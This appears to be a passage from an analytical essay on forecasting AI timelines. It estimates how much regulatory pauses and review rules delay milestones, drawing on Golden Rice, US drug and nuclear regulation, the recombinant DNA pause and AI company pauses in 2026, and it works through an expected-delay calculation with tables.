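Here *B* is the programme's total benefit, *a* is the delay in years and μ is the rate at which the economists discount future benefits. With their pessimistic estimate of *B* (about 5.6 million years of healthy life) and their discount rate of 3%, a ten-year delay would mean losing about 1.4 million years of healthy life.

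They also estimated that the Indian government's fears about the rice would have to amount to at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for ten years, to make waiting worthwhile. They call this figure the economic power of the opposition, but it does not measure lobbying, and it assumes that the government was weighing costs against benefits and that the rice was ready for it to approve.

The weakest assumption is the 2002 date. Critics pointed out that breeders still had no commercial variety more than a decade later. Versions of the rice contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, so the early plants needed a great deal of improvement. The leading version also yielded less than local varieties in Philippine field trials, and breeders switched to another around 2014. The table applies the formula to the years of delay that regulation might have caused.

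| Delay due to regulation | Healthy years of life lost in India |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.42 million |
| 5 years | 0.76 million |
| 2 years | 0.32 million |

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) defended the date in their reply, *Golden Rice*, saying that experienced rice breeders had expected it. They also argued that regulation caused some of the technical delay. Regulators approve each "event", meaning one insertion of the new genes at one place in the plant's DNA, and every approval is expensive. Developers therefore choose a single event early and breed it into local varieties, although testing many events at once would give them a better chance of finding a high-yielding one quickly.

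This argument is plausible, so nobody can cleanly divide the delay into technical and regulatory years. It establishes that breeders would have finished the rice sooner under lighter rules, but not that the rice would have been ready in 2002. The 1.4 million figure is best read as an upper estimate under the pessimistic benefit scenario. A higher estimate of the benefits would raise it, as would counting the years since 2012.

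## What the cases share and how to size a delay in a forecast

Economists cannot settle whether regulation delayed Golden Rice by two years or ten, and the delays in most of the other cases are similarly uncertain. The table compares the cases and gives pass-through where there is enough evidence to estimate it.

| Case | Stage delayed | Length | Who was covered | Did work continue? | Was time recovered? | Pass-through |
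|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5, 2026 | Release, and internal use by foreign staff | 19 days | One company | Mostly | No obvious gap in later releases | One for the public, zero to a quarter for capability |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release | About 7 weeks | One company | Yes | Customers got a later model | Unknown |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Training and internal use | Up to 25 days | One company | Partly | Probably in part | Unknown, probably below one |
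| Anthropic's later start to pre-training | Training | At least 6 weeks | One company | Smaller projects did | Some, by its own estimate | 0.05–0.07 in the AI Futures Model |
| US drug rules after 1962 | Testing and review before sale | Development went from about 2 years to most of a decade | All companies selling in the US | Yes, on other drugs | No | Unknown, above one if companies dropped projects |
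| US nuclear licensing | Permits, construction and operation | Builds averaged 9.3 years, against 4.1 in Japan | US utilities | Yes, with rework | No, and new starts stopped for three decades | Can be far above one |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Research | 7 months | Nearly all biologists in the field | Yes, outside two types of experiment | Unclear | Close to zero for insulin |
| EU halt on modified crops | Approval for sale | About 5½ years | The EU | Yes, elsewhere | No | Zero for first planting, over four for ordinary use in Europe |
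| Golden Rice | Breeding and approval | Disputed | Countries that might grow it | Yes | No | Unknown |

Pass-through ranges from about zero to more than four, and much of that range comes from which milestone is measured. The EU's halt had no effect on when farmers first grew modified crops, but Europe's wait for ordinary use has lasted over four times as long as the halt.

The low figures mostly come from single pauses during which other work continued. Pass-through rises above one when a delay changes what people decide to build. For example, American utilities stopped ordering reactors, and most European farmers never took up genetically modified crops even after approvals resumed.

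### Where AI differs

**Short product cycles.** Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 did not earn back its research and development costs in its four-month lifetime. A review as long as a drug's, 10 to 12 months, would have lasted more than twice that lifetime. The 30 days of government access in the June 2026 order would take up a quarter of the lifetime, unless rivals faced the same wait. Short cycles also mean more reviews on the way to a milestone.

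An AI company's compute can grow during a pause, which is why a one-year pause causes a delay of only 5.2 months in Gan's main scenario. A half-built reactor, by contrast, costs its owner more interest every month.

Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, so one rule could cover every American developer, much as the 1974 letter reached nearly everyone in a small field. If only one company stops, its closest competitor can still reach the milestone.

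An AI company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. This is probably the most important difference from drug development, where a company cannot use an unapproved drug to discover the next one. A review modelled on drug approval would therefore delay customers' access much more than it would delay research.

This last point has an exception. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan discusses his idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. Self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before their developers can correct them, which takes time and willing test subjects. For skills like these, a release delay also delays capability. The exception matters less for AI research, because a company's own staff can test a research model on real work.

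A rule could also cover a company's internal work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before each training run, before internal use, and before commercial release. Such a law could cause all three kinds of delay, so the low pass-through of the June interventions would be a poor guide to its effect.

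### Why past cases give no ready-made figure

We can't observe when a milestone would have arrived without a delay, so Wesseler and Zilberman had to assume that Golden Rice would have been ready in 2002. For AI, forecasters' estimates of the undelayed date change by more than most proposed rules would move it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, more than three times the 5.2-month delay in Gan's scenario. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected AI to advance too slowly. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. Using their forecasts as the undelayed path would make the pauses of 2026 appear to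 have sped AI up.

Risky products also tend to get longer reviews. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, and FDA reviewers may take longest over drugs with doubtful evidence. The most capable AI models are often the most dangerous, so a simple comparison could show that longer reviews go with greater capability even though the reviews did not cause it.

Companies plan around the reviews they expect. Some American drug firms launched abroad first, and Genentech avoided the strictest containment rules by using a synthetic insulin gene. An AI company could similarly start its safety tests earlier in training, which would shorten the measured review without counting the work of preparing for it. It could also rush out a model before a rule took effect, which would make later releases look unusually late.

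The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. American reactors took more than twice as long to build as Japanese ones but only about 1.4 times as long as French ones. Peltzman's model implies that the 1962 law cut new drugs by 66%, while the comparison with Britain gives 54%. An estimate for AI would have the same problem, since one could compare a company that paused with its own past, a rival that carried on, or a forecast.

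Finally, trends fitted to past releases already include some testing time. The AI Futures Project used surveys of Anthropic's staff to estimate how quickly coding uplift is growing. The surveys gave a 1.25-fold speed-up with Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and a fourfold speed-up with Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The gain above normal speed therefore rose from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months.

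But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Measured from Sonnet 4.5's release to that date, the doubling time falls to about 1.6 months. If Sonnet 4.5 was also used internally for six weeks before its release, the interval is seven months again and the doubling time is back to two months. A constant testing period therefore makes every date later without changing the growth rate, while a lengthening one makes growth look slower than it is.

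A forecaster who extends such a trend should therefore add only the extra testing time a rule requires. If companies already test for six weeks and the rule requires ten, the forecaster should add four.

### Capability measurements around the 2026 pauses

The pauses of 2026 were probably too short to show up in benchmark data. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests into one score. In August, the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning would set the score back by about 0.6 points, and Anthropic's six-week delay by about 1.7.

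A single model can differ from the trend by much more. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the index, so the group adjusted its survey-based estimate, lengthening the doubling time from about two months to 3.5. At that rate, the growth in uplift would have taken about twelve and a half months instead of seven, which implies that the model came five or six months ahead of trend. A delay of a few weeks would be hard to detect among differences of that size.

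Data from inside the companies might be more sensitive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with figures on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that the forecasts were wrong.

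OpenAI's pauses fell within those months and may account for part of the shortfall. If all progress had stopped for 25 days, OpenAI would have lost about a fifth of a four-month period. Its restrictions on internal use could matter more, because frontier models could not run code on the company's research clusters for a time, and staff may have given them shorter tasks as a result. But a 25-day pause cannot explain most of a very large gap, so Naam's explanation probably accounts for most of it.

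Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's review found a speed-up instead, after four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The two results cover different companies and kinds of task, and neither separates the effect of a pause from everything else that changed. A better test would compare OpenAI with a company that did not pause, such as Google, using the same measure for both.

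### How long a rule takes to arrive

A rule can delay a milestone only if it takes effect first. Governments and research agencies have moved at very different speeds.

| Rule | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 | Release, June 9, 2026 | Order, June 12 | 3 days |
| Interim NIH rules on recombinant DNA | Scientists' letter, July 1974 | Adoption, February 1975 | 7 months |
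| Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts | Enron's collapse, December 2001 | Law, July 2002 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 on AI transparency | ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | Passage, September 2025 | 34 months |
| EU rules on gene-edited plants | Commission proposal, July 2023 | Expected application, mid-2028 | About 5 years |

Amodei wanted transparency laws first and stricter ones later, while expecting powerful AI within one or two years. Transformer criticises this plan by pointing to SB 53, a fairly light law that came almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and questions why binding rules would follow in less than one year. The comparison probably exaggerates the time a legislature needs, because California's lawmakers did not start writing SB 53 as soon as ChatGPT appeared. But the three years also include the time people needed to recognise the problem, which a forecaster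 has to count too.

Passing a law is also only part of the process. The commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog who expects the process to take four to six years puts passage at the midpoint. The commenter cites Sarbanes-Oxley, which followed a visible disaster with identified victims, as one of the fast cases.

The government can act faster under existing powers than through a new law, but courts may block it. The commenter notes that the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that an emergency economic law did not authorise peacetime tariffs, and expects courts to resist similar uses against AI companies. The June order shows that the government can act without a new law, though the order lasted only 19 days and mainly affected customers. A forecaster should therefore treat a quick order and a lasting statute as separate possibilities, each with its own probability,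 length and pass-through.

The time available has also shrunk since the August forecasts. Mother Jones reports that after METR's November report, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat below half. If work on a law began in December 2026 and took as long as SB 53, the law would arrive in October 2029.

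### A worked example

To add a possible rule to a forecast, start with the no-slowdown forecast and estimate four things: the chance that someone imposes the rule, the time needed to adopt it, its length and its pass-through. If the rule would arrive in time, its average effect is

average delay = chance of the rule × length × pass-through

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. In Gan's main scenario, the pause delays the end of takeoff by 5.2 months, a pass-through of 0.43. The average delay is 0.3 × 5.2, or about 1.6 months. But the actual delay would be either zero or 5.2 months, so a forecaster should keep both outcomes rather than move every date by the average.

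The chance of a pause also depends on how much time there is to arrange one. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* says that pauses in general are more likely if AI develops slowly and if a frightening accident comes first. Suppose the no-slowdown forecast has five equally likely dates for the end of takeoff, and the chance of a pause is higher for each later date.

| End of takeoff without a pause | Chance of a pause in time | Average delay |
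|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 0% | None |
| Month 24 | 15% | 0.8 months |
| Month 36 | 30% | 1.6 months |
| Month 48 | 45% | 2.3 months |
| Month 60 | 60% | 3.1 months |

The chance of a pause still averages 30% and the average delay is still 1.6 months, but the earliest date does not move and the latest moves most. The chance that takeoff ends after month 60 rises from zero to 12%, twice what it would be with a 30% chance of a pause at every date. A possible pause therefore does little to protect against the fastest takeoffs, which leave people the least time to prepare.

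The next table returns to a flat 30% chance and changes one input at a time. The delays come from Gan's takeoff equation.

| Change | Delay if the pause happens | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.2 months | 1.6 months |
| 10% chance of a pause | 5.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 60% chance of a pause | 5.2 months | 3.1 months |
| Pause lasts 6 months | 2.4 months | 0.7 months |
| Pause lasts 24 months | 12.5 months | 3.8 months |
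| Pause begins in month 12 of takeoff | 9.3 months | 2.8 months |
| Compute stops growing during the pause | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| Rule comes too late for two of the five dates | 5.2 months | 0.9 months |

Doubling the pause more than doubles the delay. Extra chips can shorten the takeoff that follows, but by no more than its original 18 months, however long the company waits.

The length of takeoff is uncertain, and it affects the delays from different rules in opposite ways. The year-long pause adds 8.1 months to a nine-month takeoff but only 2.0 months to a 36-month one. By the same equation, limiting capability research to 10% of compute adds about 7 months to a nine-month takeoff, 10 months to an 18-month one and 13 months to a 36-month one. A forecaster who runs a simulation should therefore draw a takeoff length for each run and calculate the delay from it, instead of adding a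 fixed number of months to every run.

**The chance of a rule.** Published estimates give little help. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *labs pausing large training runs* (2024) asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. A prediction market listed in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* covers any safety pause in training or development at any of four companies before 2027, and one price implied a 13% chance. Read literally, its rules would count OpenAI's two-week pause last summer. Whether a pause is rare or has already happened depends on the question's wording, so a forecaster should define the rule before choosing its probability.

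**Long agreements.** Estimates of the chance of a joint American and Chinese pause vary widely. Plan A gives such a pause, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, while Astral Codex Ten gives a 40% chance to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thinks such a pause could gain 20 to 50 years, but he puts the chance of success at only 15% if the United States opened negotiations today.

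Agreements this long can affect the average more than everything else combined. Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If his 40% chance applied to a pause that began before that milestone and delayed it by the full 20 years, the average date would slip by eight years and the median would move from 2034 to between 2045 and 2047. These assumptions favor a long delay, since the pause might come after the milestone and Alexander says the two countries might not need the full 20 years.

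The length of the pause is hard to limit in advance. Rodriguez and Cox note that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. For a rule like that, lengthening takeoff in the model makes more sense than adding a fixed delay before it.

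### Should forecasts leave slowdowns out?

Cotra's influential 2020 forecast of transformative AI did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. One critic replied that regulation could be the most important factor, and that if it delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that ignored it would look bad in hindsight. The critic accepted that a forecast does not mislead anyone if it openly assumes no such delay.

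Others doubted that regulation would matter that much. They expected governments to act too late or to want the technology for themselves, and pointed out how quickly Covid-19 rules lapsed. The critic answered that chip factories are few, expensive and easy for governments to control, and that countries had limited nuclear weapons without the world government that Bertrand Russell thought necessary. The events of June 2026 gave both sides evidence, because they showed that a government can act within days, but the action barely affected research.

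The AI Futures Project leaves slowdowns out of its forecasts because it considers this more informative than guessing how likely they are. This is reasonable for a government deciding whether to impose a pause, since it needs to know the date without one. An investor or a student choosing a career needs a date that accounts for all likely rules, and a no-slowdown forecast will on average be too early for them.

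Readers can easily miss the assumption. The Astral Codex Ten timelines assume no international pause, which is stated in a footnote, but the same post gives a 40% chance of one. Anyone who quotes "50% by 2034" without the footnote leaves out a condition that the author thinks could well fail.

Cotra's newer dates show how quickly the technical part of a forecast can change. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, an interview from earlier in 2026, gives the early 2030s for AI that beats the best people at any remote computer task. By November, Mother Jones reports, she was writing that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she also called for much more and much better evidence. If she had included a guess about regulation in those dates, readers could not tell how much of the change came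 from the technology.

Mixing policy forecasts with capability forecasts already causes confusion elsewhere. In a comment on the August update, a professional forecaster said that a loose expectation of an AI pause had influenced forecasts of job automation made for Metaculus. Another reader on the AI Futures Project's blog asked for a second group to publish regular policy forecasts alongside the capability forecasts. Separate forecasts would be better, because averaging forecasts that include a pause with others that exclude it produces a date that fits neither case.

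Some forecasting workshops have gone further and asked conditional questions. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters estimated how likely a policy such as compute restrictions would be after a serious warning, and how likely a later development, such as AI that improves itself, would be with and without the policy. Forecasters could do the same with Lifland's recommendations of December 1. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seems determined to race, he wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing. Forecasters could give each path its own probability and date for superintelligence.

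The difference between two such dates would still not equal the delay caused by the policy. Governments are more likely to pause after an accident, or when AI advances slowly enough for them to react, so AI might arrive later in the futures with a pause even if the pause itself caused no delay. To isolate the policy's effect, forecasters would have to assume the same accident and the same rate of progress in both futures and change only the policy.
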